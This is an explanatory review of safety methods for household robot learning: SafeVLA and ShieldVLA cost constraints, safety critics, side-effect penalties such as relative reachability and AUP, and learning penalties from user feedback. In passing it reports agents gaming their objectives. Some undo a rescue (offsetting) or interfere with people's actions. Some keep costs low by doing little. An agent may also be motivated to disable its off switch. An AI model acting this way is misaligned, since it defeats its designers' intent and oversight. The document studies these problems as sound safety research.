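Fragile collections come closest to the wine glass, but the published procedure doesn't check whether objects are fragile. It groups movable objects by position and reports a violation if the robot touches an object in a crowded group whose state has changed. A cluster of plastic cups would therefore be treated the same as a cluster of wine glasses, and a glass standing alone might count only as a critical point. To find critical points, the simulator pushes each object slightly and marks those that move too far as unstable. The cost is also the same whether a glass slides or breaks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real robots would need costs weighted by severity, but they chose equal costs because severity depends so much on context.

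Zhang and colleagues started with SPOC, a model trained by imitation. They trained it further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that keeps each change to the policy small, and the multiplier update above. They added the five costs and applied one multiplier to the sum.

The budget is a fifth of the cost that FLaRe reached. FLaRe trains the same starting model with reinforcement learning but rewards only the task. For fetching, a fifth is almost nine violations per episode, so the robot must be much safer than one trained with FLaRe but can still break objects without exceeding the budget.

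| Task | FLaRe, task reward only | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% success, 12.4 violations | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as 83.58% less cumulative cost than FLaRe and 3.85% higher success. The cost figure is the drop in the sum of the three averages, and two thirds of that drop comes from fetching. The success figure is relative, and the absolute gain is about three percentage points.

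The improvement has little to do with fragile objects. Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's violations and fragile collections 2%, in a breakdown that seems, from its totals, to cover the object-finding task. Violations involving fragile collections fell 90%, from 0.25 to 0.025 per episode. Contact with dangerous equipment was rare but roughly tripled relative to FLaRe, from 0.02 to 0.065. A single budget for total violations allows this increase, because a robot that bumps into fewer walls can touch more stoves and still stay within the budget.

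### Does the adaptive multiplier help?

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with several fixed penalties. None of the models that stayed within the cost limit matched SafeVLA's success rate, which supports letting the algorithm find the multiplier.

The later *SafeDojo* (2026) reports less favourable results with a similar multiplier, which it used to train a robot arm on simulated tabletop tasks. On one task, the arm completed 60% of attempts with an adaptive multiplier and 68% with a fixed one. The share of attempts completed without a collision was 48% with the adaptive multiplier and 46% with the fixed one, so adaptation made hardly any difference to safe completions.

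The starting value of the adaptive multiplier mattered much more. Safe completions were 38% when it started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6, because training included only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left the multiplier little time to recover from a poor start. Although the designer no longer had to fix w, they still had to choose its starting value. The costs in this training were also predicted by a learned model, so a policy whose predicted costs met the budget may still have exceeded it when handling the objects.

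### Altered scenes and impossible tasks

Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the test houses, or all three, without retraining the model. On average, success fell by between 1.5 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Violations rose more noticeably when the colours of walls and floors changed, going from 9.0 to 15.3 per episode during fetching. Changing only the lighting made little difference to fetching, with 8.5 violations per episode. The table for these tests gives 9.0 violations for fetching in unaltered scenes, but the main results give 8.1, so whether SafeVLA met its fetching budget depends on which table is used.

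In a harder test with unfamiliar goals and instructions, every model failed nearly every time. FLaRe kept colliding with things and averaged 72 violations per episode, compared with 15 for SPOC and 2.2 for SafeVLA. For a household robot this matters as much as the success rate, because a robot that can't work out how to reach a mug should at least avoid knocking other things off the shelf. SafeVLA also made objects fall less often, 0.19 times per episode compared with 0.68 for FLaRe, although its training costs did not cover this kind of damage.

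Much of this came from the risky scenes in the training data, because a budget can only discourage damage that the robot has a chance to do in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model under the same constraint but in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, it committed nearly three times as many violations in the object-finding test.

On real hardware, Zhang and colleagues show videos of a two-armed robot picking up objects but report no success rates. *SafeDojo* applied SafeVLA's method to another model and tested it on Franka arms with a box in the way, making ten attempts at each of five tasks. The robot completed 20 of the 50 attempts, 18 of them without touching the box. The same model trained with PPO on task reward alone completed 18, only 7 of them without touching the box. The difference in contact-free completions is large, though the test was small and a box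 is easier to see than a wine glass.

### Soft limits and excess caution

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticise the constraint used in this kind of training as soft, because it limits only the expected total cost and doesn't indicate whether a particular attempt can still end safely. They also argue that penalising cost throughout training biases the robot towards caution even where nothing is at risk.

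The objection that this kind of limit is soft is correct by definition. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same kind, states that it does not guarantee that every run stays within budget. Such a limit allows SafeVLA's eight or nine violations per fetch.

The evidence for excess caution is weaker. SafeVLA's success rate rose on all three of its own tasks. In *SafeDojo*'s simulated tests, it completed 54% of attempts, compared with 52% for the model before reinforcement learning. However, on tasks with two objects to put away, it completed 38%, compared with the earlier model's 45%, and needed more steps. A bias towards caution should show up in roughly this kind of task.

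A policy can also keep its cost low by doing little. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained a simulated racing car with similar methods and found that policies with lower costs had mostly just driven shorter distances. None of the cars completed even one stage of the route. A kitchen robot could likewise avoid breaking glasses by not attempting its task.

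### The safety value

Tayal and Nambi replace the running total of costs with a *safety value*, an estimate of the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. The margin ℓ(s) is positive when a state is safe and negative when it breaks a rule, so a negative safety value means the robot can no longer avoid failure. Suppose the margin is the gap in centimetres between the arm and a glass. If the arm is 2 centimetres from the glass but needs 3 to stop, the margin is +2 and the safety value is −1, because even the hardest braking would carry the arm a centimetre too far.

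Without discounting or chance, the definition is

V(s) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t)

where the robot starts in s and follows the policy π. It can also be written one step at a time:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)}

The safety value is the worst margin from now on, which is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the best next action. An ordinary value function instead sums rewards or costs over time, so many small costs can equal one large one.

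To learn it from experience, Tayal and Nambi use a discounted version that also scores individual actions:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]}

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which credits this form to a 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues, explains that repeated updates are not guaranteed to converge on a single answer without the discount. The discount makes each update shrink the gap between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous size, and the result approaches the undiscounted safety value as γ approaches 1.

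Suppose the arm is sliding towards the glass too fast to stop. Its margin falls from 5 centimetres to 2 and then to −1, where it stays. With γ at 0.99, the last state has a value of −1, the one before it 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.97, and the first −0.91. The first value is negative because the arm will hit the glass, even though it is still 5 centimetres away.

### How the gate works

A neural network, the *safety critic*, learns Q while the robot model trains. At each observation the training procedure asks the critic to score the action the policy would choose:

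- If the score is above a small threshold δ, the policy learns only from the task reward, with no penalty for damage.
- If it is at or below δ, the policy ignores the task reward and changes its action in the direction that raises the safety value.

With ShieldVLA's gate, the arm would learn to move quickly on the way to the shelf. When it is close to the glass and moving too fast, it would learn only to recover. The cost budget has a smaller role, with a multiplier that adjusts how strongly training favours recovery, but only where the critic predicts danger. The gate is used only in training. The policy then runs alone, so ShieldVLA does not check each motion for safety.

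The gate can let risky actions through when outcomes are random, because the update averages over them. Suppose a safe state has a margin of +1 and a collision −5, values that Tayal and Nambi used in one of their tests. A direct reach that breaks the glass 10% of the time would score about 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. This is above every threshold they used, so the robot would learn to reach directly with no penalty. With those margins, the gate would activate only when the chance of breakage approached one in six. A negative score implies certain failure only if the robot's actions have predictable results and the critic is accurate.

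The margins come from a vision-language model, which rates camera images on a few questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. For Safety-CHORES, the questions follow SafeVLA's five types, including whether the robot has disturbed fragile objects. A simple statistical fit then turns the ratings into margins, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened.

These ratings are poor at spotting danger in a single image. On 160 test images from a simulated wheeled robot, a dangerous view just before contact received a worse rating than a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tetteh and Fleming had a similar problem with CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image fits a description, because its danger scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision. ShieldVLA still produced better policies than SafeVLA, perhaps because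 even a weak signal is useful when added up over millions of steps.

### Fetching and reaching past a cylinder

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA in five simulated environments, two of which involve a robot arm. One is the fetching task from Safety-CHORES. The other is Franka-Reach, in which a Franka arm must move its gripper to a target on a table without touching an upright cylinder. They counted an attempt as successful only if it involved no violation.

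| Method | Fetching: safe success | Fetching: cost | Franka-Reach: safe success | Franka-Reach: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 15% | 14.1 | 10% | 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 34% | 8.98 | 34% | 13.4 |
| ShieldVLA | 49% | 5.50 | 45% | 3.50 |

SafeVLA scores 34% at fetching here and about 64% in its own paper because the count here is stricter. Its costs are nearly the same in both. If the two policies are comparable, almost half of SafeVLA's completed fetches included at least one violation.

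ShieldVLA improved on SafeVLA in all five environments. The paper's headline figure is a 57% average cost reduction, but its table gives 47% if each environment counts equally and 55% if the costs are summed. When Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA with three random seeds, its safe success rate varied by only a few percentage points, much less than its lead over SafeVLA.

Franka-Reach is closer to the wine glass case because an arm has to pass an upright object, but it is much simpler. The only obstacle is a cylinder 16 centimetres across and 55 tall, and there is always a free path to the target. The arm doesn't grasp anything, and the cylinder cannot break. Even so, more than half of ShieldVLA's attempts failed or broke a rule. All of the paper's evidence comes from simulation, and Tayal and Nambi expect that a real robot would need the image ratings recalibrated and a new threshold.

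### Is it the gate or the critic?

ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in its critic and its gate, so the main results don't show which one helps. Tayal and Nambi separated the two effects in a test on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive to a coloured ball. They kept the trained critic and the image ratings but replaced the gate with a penalty on negative safety values, weighted by an adaptive multiplier.

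| Method | Safe success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| Safety critic with a penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| Safety critic with the gate | 54% | 6.9 |

With the penalty, the new critic nearly halved the cost but did not change the success rate. Adding the gate, which applied the penalty only near danger, raised success by 21 percentage points and lowered the cost a little further. This is the best evidence for the complaint about excess caution, because the robot had the same information about danger in both cases. However, nobody has repeated the test with an arm, and an arm in a crowded cupboard is near something most of the time.

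The gate's performance also depends on whether the margin distinguishes degrees of danger. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the image ratings with the two-valued margin of +1 and −5, safe success in Franka-Reach fell from 45% to 25%, and cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2. They attribute the lower success to the gate intervening too early, because the margin has no values between safe and unsafe.

Fetching showed the opposite pattern. Safe success rose from 49% to 60%, but the average cost also rose, from 5.5 to 7.1. More fetches ended without a violation, so the rest must have gone considerably worse. An owner who wants the least breakage overall would prefer the image ratings, while one who wants the most flawless deliveries would prefer the cruder signal.

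The threshold δ also has to be chosen. In a toy driving task, raising it from 0 to 0.15 reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while safe success fell only from 42% to 41%. With glasses on both sides of the mug, the arm would have less room for this extra margin.

### Changed colours and lighting

Tayal and Nambi also altered the look of three environments after training, though not that of Franka-Reach. The figures for fetching are the most relevant:

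| Fetching test | SafeVLA: safe success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: safe success | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| New colours | 31% | 15.1 | 45% | 6.20 |
| New lighting | 32% | 8.33 | 45% | 6.33 |
| Both | 30% | 12.66 | 45% | 7.18 |

ShieldVLA still outperformed SafeVLA under every alteration, and the new colours raised its cost far less than SafeVLA's. Under new lighting alone, SafeVLA's cost fell slightly and ShieldVLA's rose, so the gap narrowed. In the Safety-CHORES navigation task, ShieldVLA's cost fell under every alteration.

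Tayal and Nambi attribute the result to the critic's estimates becoming more pessimistic when images look unfamiliar, which causes the gate to activate earlier. But they also say that the policy runs without the critic or gate after training, so neither could have affected these tests. More likely, the policy had learned to stay farther from obstacles, which would leave more room for error when the colours changed.

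## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Penalties, budgets and gates cover only the damage that someone has listed. SafeVLA's five kinds of violation include a knife falling off a table but not wine soaking into a cookbook. Several researchers have therefore looked for one general penalty that would protect everything in the kitchen without a list. Most of their proposals reduce the robot's reward when it removes future options, such as using a glass again.

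In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues separate two choices that any such penalty involves. At each step the robot receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where s′ is the *baseline*, the state with which the penalty compares the actual one, and d is the *deviation measure*, which puts a number on the difference. The weight β plays the part of w in a damage penalty. It has to be large enough to deter needless damage and small enough to permit the changes that the task requires.

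### Relative reachability

One candidate for d is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task requires the robot to crack an egg, breaking a glass as well would add no further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the robot can no longer reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

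R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. R is 1 if the robot is already there and 0 if it can never get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. States that have become easier to reach don't offset the loss.

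Suppose the wine glass is either intact on the left of the shelf, intact on the right, or broken, and nothing else in the kitchen matters. The glass starts on the left. The arm needs one step to slide it across or to break it, and γ_r is 0.99.

| State to reach | From the untouched glass | After a nudge to the right | After a breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, left | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Intact, right | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
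| Broken | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| **Deviation d** | 0 | 0.003 | 0.663 |

The nudge makes only the left position harder to reach, so its deviation is 0.01/3. Breaking the glass puts both intact states out of reach, so its deviation is (1 + 0.99)/3, or 199 times as much. If sliding the glass back took ten steps instead of one, the nudge's deviation would be 0.032, still a small fraction of the deviation from breaking it. In the mug example, if the robot incurs the penalty once per broken glass, the detour is the best option for any β between about 1.7 and 128.

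The measure increases with the amount of damage, but each further breakage adds less. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, each either intact or broken, in which breaking one incurs a penalty of 1/2. By the same formula, breaking both incurs a penalty of 3/4, so the second breakage adds half as much as the first. In a cupboard of ten glasses, the tenth breakage would add about a thousandth, so a robot that had already smashed several would have little reason to be careful with the rest.

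### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one the robot learns Q_i(s, a), the most discounted reward it could still collect on that goal after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses

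PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the result does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Here λ is a fixed weight, unlike the multiplier that SafeVLA adjusts during training.

For example, suppose the auxiliary goals are filling the wine glass and wiping the shelf, with values of 0.9 and 0.8 if the arm does nothing. Breaking the glass reduces the first value to 0, and the shards get in the way of wiping, which reduces the second to 0.7. The penalty is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, or 0.59 after dividing by 1.7, the sum of the original values. Sliding the glass slightly farther away might reduce only the first value, to 0.88, for a scaled penalty of 0.01.

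Because the formula takes absolute differences, it penalises gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage a robot from disabling its off switch, which would make it better able to pursue almost any goal. The drawback in a kitchen is that the formula also penalises an arm for standing a fallen glass upright.

The auxiliary goals can be random. In one of Turner and colleagues' test worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. They take this as a sign that a robot's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Breaking something useful hampers many goals, probably including the one the designer failed to write down.

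### Interference and offsetting

If the baseline is the kitchen as it was when the robot started, which is the obvious choice, the robot also loses reward for irreversible changes that people make. When its owner is about to crack the last egg into a pan, the robot can lower its penalty by taking the egg away.

Krakovna and colleagues called this *interference* and demonstrated it in a gridworld, a simulated board where an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. When relative reachability was measured from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, even though it could have reached its goal in the same number of steps without touching the dish.

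Comparing the kitchen with how it would have been if the robot had never acted removes this incentive, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. However, this *inaction baseline* can cause *offsetting*. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell off the end. The vase would have broken without the agent, so rescuing it counted as a lasting deviation from the baseline, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Relative reachability without a discount avoided this because lifting the vase was reversible and so incurred no penalty.

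Turner and colleagues proposed the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot is penalised once, when it makes a change, and gains nothing by undoing the change later. Comparing only the immediate results misses delayed effects. When the robot places a vase on a moving conveyor belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it falls, it would fall even if the robot did nothing, so the robot incurs no penalty. The planner can catch such effects by simulating both the action and inaction, with the robot idle afterwards in each case, and comparing the outcomes.

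Even with forecasts, this baseline can remove an agent's incentive to undo a hazard it has created. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. An arm that slides the wine glass to a draughty edge of the shelf to reach the mug would likewise have no incentive to slide it back.

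They therefore recommend running the inaction baseline from the start of the episode, which brings back the risk of offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the agent should close the door but should not return the vase to the belt, because opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas keeping the vase intact was its purpose. None of these baselines distinguishes the two cases, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

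### Rewarding future tasks

The 2020 paper also derives a penalty from a simpler premise, that side effects matter because somebody may want the robot to do something else afterwards. The robot receives an extra reward for its ability to complete a possible future task:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s)]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the robot would need to complete it from state s. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. The experiments treated every possible state as an equally likely goal. Many of those goals involve an intact glass, so breaking the glass lowers the extra reward.

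On its own, this would encourage the robot to interfere with the owner to save the egg for later tasks. The method therefore compares the robot with a hypothetical one that has done nothing so far, and replaces N_i(s) with the larger of the two robots' step counts. If somebody else breaks the glass, neither robot can ever fill it, so that task adds nothing whatever the real robot does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when actions have predictable outcomes. In that case, the method also gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The proof doesn't cover a kitchen where a push topples the glass only some of the time.

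### What does "do nothing" mean for an arm holding a tray?

All of these methods except the starting-state baseline need a definition of inaction. Krakovna and colleagues defined it in 2018 as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. They acknowledged that this definition fails for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the car isn't penalised for spilling coffee on its seats.

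A similar problem arises for an arm carrying a tray of glasses if its joints go slack without power. The default outcome is then a dropped tray, so dropping it incurs no penalty. AUP would even favour dropping it, because an arm that keeps hold of the tray can do more with the glasses than the default allows, and the formula penalises any difference.

Defining inaction as holding still with the motors on works for the tray but not for pouring, because an arm that holds still while tilting a bottle over a glass floods the counter. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts design a fallback policy known to be safe, though they note that this takes time and isn't always feasible. For the kitchen arm, the fallback might be to set down whatever it holds, which is itself a manipulation task.

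### Listing the permitted changes

A designer can avoid some of these puzzles by listing the changes a robot may cause. TurnTrout's *Worrying about the Vase* describes one such method, *whitelisting*, in which the robot keeps a set of probabilities for what each object is. When an action shifts probability from one class to another, say from "glass" to "shards", the robot is penalised in proportion to the shift unless that change is on the list. Forgetting an entry makes the robot too cautious, rather than letting it do harm as a gap in a list of prohibitions would.

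TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 random gridworlds. An ordinary learner broke over 80 vases, while one with a whitelist of allowed changes finished every world without a side effect at reasonable levels of sensor noise. But the whitelisted agent is "clingy", since it also has an incentive to stop other people from making unlisted changes. The method also depends on how objects are classified. A wine glass with a hairline crack would probably still be classified as a wine glass, so the robot would receive no penalty for cracking it.

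### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

The early experiments mostly confirmed that each repair fixes the failure it was designed for. In the 2018 tests, relative reachability and AUP with the stepwise baseline avoided interference, offsetting and pushing a box into a corner. In the five worlds of the 2019 study, AUP passed every test when the agent had a perfect forecasting model. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two of them, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used the same design choices as AUP.

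The 2020 future-task experiments also show how the computation scales. The figures are average side effects per episode, except in the sushi column, which counts interference.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
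| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for reversibility gave the agent no reason to push the boxes carefully, because the agent could not restore the starting state after moving a box or collecting a coin. The future-task reward did give it a reason, but the exact method ran out of memory on the board with three boxes, and the neural network that replaced it still left about one box per episode stuck.

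SafeLife is a harder test, built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and its side-effect score measures how much it has disturbed patterns of green cells that don't count towards its reward. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, described both relative reachability and AUP as needing more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

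Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to it with a single auxiliary reward. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress the agent's observations into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
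|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% as many | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty that counted changed cells caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, though it earned less reward. It usually earned no reward where new cells kept appearing. AUP was sensitive to its settings. It did surprisingly poorly with four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one, and with a large enough λ the agent stopped moving. The team also tested the agents in the environments they had trained in, so we can't tell from the table how they would do in a new one.

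### From a grid to a shelf

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. Suppose five objects can each stand in 100 places or be broken. Even ignoring the arm's joints, that makes about 10¹⁰ states and 10²⁰ pairs. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, which is why it could scale to SafeLife's billions of states. But the agent learned that function partly by acting at random, and a real arm that acted at random among wine glasses would break them before it had learned the penalty.

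Real positions are also continuous, so the arm will never return the glass to precisely the same spot, and an exact definition of reversibility would count every nudge as irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving credit for getting close, with a reward of e^(−δ) at distance δ from the target state. The designer must then choose how to measure distance, and a measure based on positions alone would ignore cracks.

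A rigid-body simulator has the same problem. Without a "broken" state, the table for the glass loses its last row and column, and the robot's model treats a shattering blow as a slide to the right. The deviation is then 0.01/2, or 0.005, instead of 0.663. No value of β can fix this, because β scales the penalties for breaking the glass and nudging it by the same factor.

DamageSim's health state could supply the missing distinction. With health in whole points, an object that loses five points also loses access to about 5% of its possible states, so relative reachability would roughly track lost health. Any error in the damage thresholds would still affect the combined measure. The result would also depend on the robot's skills. If the gripper cannot pick up a fallen glass, the penalty for toppling one would be close to the penalty for breaking it, even though the owner could easily stand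 a toppled glass back up.

### Related work on robots

No trial of relative reachability, AUP or the future-task method on a robot arm appears to have been published. Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did the closest work on hardware in *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning*. Their planner uses a learned model to estimate how much a finished arrangement will add to the cost of later tasks, such as by blocking access to a cabinet. In simulation, it lowered the average cost per task by 32.7% when the robot had to move among movable obstacles and by 16.7% when it loaded cabinets. They also demonstrated it on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm.

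*Courteous Anticipation* (2026) extends this approach to the future tasks of other robots in the same space. In a simulated home with two robots, it reduced total cost by 10.4% compared with planning each task on its own. These planners share the premise of the future-task method, but the experiments measured extra work, not breakage. The planners would protect the wine glass only if somebody expected to need it later and the model could represent its loss.

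The planner in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) estimates reachability from camera images. It learns a distance d(x, y), the fewest blocks of actions needed to get from image x to image y. Training pushes up the distance between random images but keeps it at most 1 between consecutive ones. If no recorded episode leads from a fallen agent back to a standing one, nothing keeps the distance from fallen to standing small.

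The distance therefore has to be asymmetric. In the paper's example, an agent falls through ice in one step and can't get out. If the way back also counted as one step, the fall could add at most one step to the estimated time to the goal. The same reasoning applies to a glass that takes one step to break and can never become whole. However, the planner uses this distance only to keep its own goal reachable, so it does not penalise breaking a glass if the mug still arrives. Raising a discount factor to the power of such a distance would give an estimate of R for relative reachability, if the training images included broken glasses.

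A simpler option is to classify actions in advance as reversible or irreversible. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) lets a repair robot take a reversible action unless a precondition is known to be false, but requires the robot to verify every precondition of an irreversible one. In the kitchen, the arm could reach for a mug that might not be there, but would have to confirm that there is a shelf under the glass before letting go. Somebody still has to classify the actions, and a push can be reversible or irreversible depending on how close the glass is to the edge.

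*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies AUP outside robotics, adapting its penalty to restrain software agents. It replaces the value functions with scores from several overseers and adjusts λ after each observed failure.

### A cheap glass and an heirloom

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the penalty for breaking a supermarket wine glass, a great-grandmother's crystal glass or a glass the owner was about to throw away is the same if each can stand in equally many places. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a chemical plant that is penalised for the mass of its waste, whatever the waste contains. The plant may then use a process that produces a little toxic waste instead of one that produces a lot of harmless waste, and changing λ doesn't help.

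Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, and in AUP the designer can choose auxiliary goals that involve the heirloom. Either way, somebody has to say what is valuable, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Krakovna and colleagues also propose getting the weights from people's feedback instead.

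## Learning from people which effects are unwanted

A robot's designer usually doesn't know which glass in a kitchen is an heirloom, but the people who use the kitchen do. The robot can therefore start with a model that covers only its task and learn a separate penalty for side effects from its users. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, studied this approach and an alternative in which the user rearranges the room. They consider only effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, appear immediately after an action, and occur every time the robot takes that action in the same situation.

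### How much of the task to give up

Their robot pursues two objectives in a fixed order. It works out the highest task reward it can expect, V*, and then considers only policies whose expected task reward V^π is close enough to it:

V* − V^π ≤ δ

Among these policies, it picks the one with the lowest learned penalty. The allowance δ, called the *slack*, limits how much task reward the robot may give up to prevent damage, whereas a cost budget limits the damage itself.

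In the mug example, the direct reach delivers the mug in 95% of attempts and the detour in 85%. If the slack is below 10 percentage points, the robot reaches directly, no matter how much the owner values the glass. If the slack is at least 10 points but below 95, it takes the detour. At 95 points, it stops, because the slack allows it to abandon the task and stopping never breaks the glass.

An algorithm in the same paper finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. It removes every harmful action, plans again and measures how much task reward the robot loses. In the test problems, the loss was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. For the mug, even the detour sometimes breaks the glass, so the algorithm would return infinity and the owner would have to choose the slack.

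### What each kind of feedback teaches

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated grid worlds. In one, a robot pushed a box across a room with surfaces it could dirty. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Severe effects had a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5. The robot used the feedback to train a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict penalties in situations it had not asked about.

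Corrections, in which the user stops the robot and names an acceptable action, required the fewest samples, but somebody has to watch the robot constantly. Having the user approve or reject randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced side effects after 500 answers, if the user rejected mild effects as well as severe ones. Demonstrations were less reliable, and adding more did not always help. The robot learned nothing about situations that the demonstrator never entered, and it treated every departure from a demonstration as harmful, even when several actions were fine.

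Yes-or-no approval worked less well when some damage was unavoidable. If a user rejects every harmful action, dirtying a rug and ruining it receive the same penalty, so the robot doesn't learn to prefer the lesser harm.

All the methods performed worse when the robot's state left out a feature that the user's answers depended on. Without a variable for floor type, the robot could not learn why the user accepted a push in one place and rejected the same push in another. A kitchen robot that represents both the heirloom and a supermarket glass as "glass" would get similarly contradictory answers.

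### Rearranging the room

The user can also move the glass. In *environment shaping*, the user watches sample runs, estimates the damage, and tries the change with the highest value of

reduction in penalty − cost of the change

The robot then plans again. If it can no longer do its task within the slack, the user undoes the change.

Suppose breaking a glass carries a penalty of 10 and a direct reach breaks it 10% of the time. Moving the glass to another shelf avoids an expected penalty of 1 per fetch, so if the move itself carries a penalty of 5, it is offset after five fetches.

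One box-pushing test allowed 24 possible changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase to a corner. A simulated user needed to watch at most five runs to find a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's route. Feedback failed in the same test, but the comparison was unfair to it because the robot had no slack and its state did not include the rug. In a driving test with 25% slack, trying every available change eliminated the side effects after ten observed runs, while trying four changes only reduced them.

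Shaping can prevent damage that no plan could have avoided in the original room, and it doesn't require the robot to learn anything. But it assumes that the robot repeats one task. If the robot is later asked to fetch the sugar, a glass that was moved to clear the path to the mug may now be in the way.

### Choosing the question and its format

Asking about every situation would exhaust the user. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand et al., 2026) lets the robot choose both which situations to ask about and what form the question takes. In one test world, the robot crosses a room that contains vases. Breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect with a penalty of 5, breaking one on a hard floor is severe with a penalty of 10, and each move carries a penalty of 1. If moves always succeeded, a robot that had learned these penalties would take up to five extra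 steps to avoid breaking a vase on carpet and up to ten to avoid breaking one on a hard floor.

The robot first groups similar situations into clusters, for example those with no vase, a vase on carpet and a vase on a hard floor. It starts by asking the same number of questions about each cluster. After each round of answers, it asks more about the clusters where its predictions were wrong, but always at least one question about every cluster. The situations it selects to ask about are called *critical states*.

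It then chooses one of these formats:

- *approval*: the user accepts or rejects an action
- *correction*: the user replaces a bad action with an acceptable one
- *ranking*: the user picks the safer of two actions
- *demonstration*: the user shows a safe action, and the robot compares it with its own

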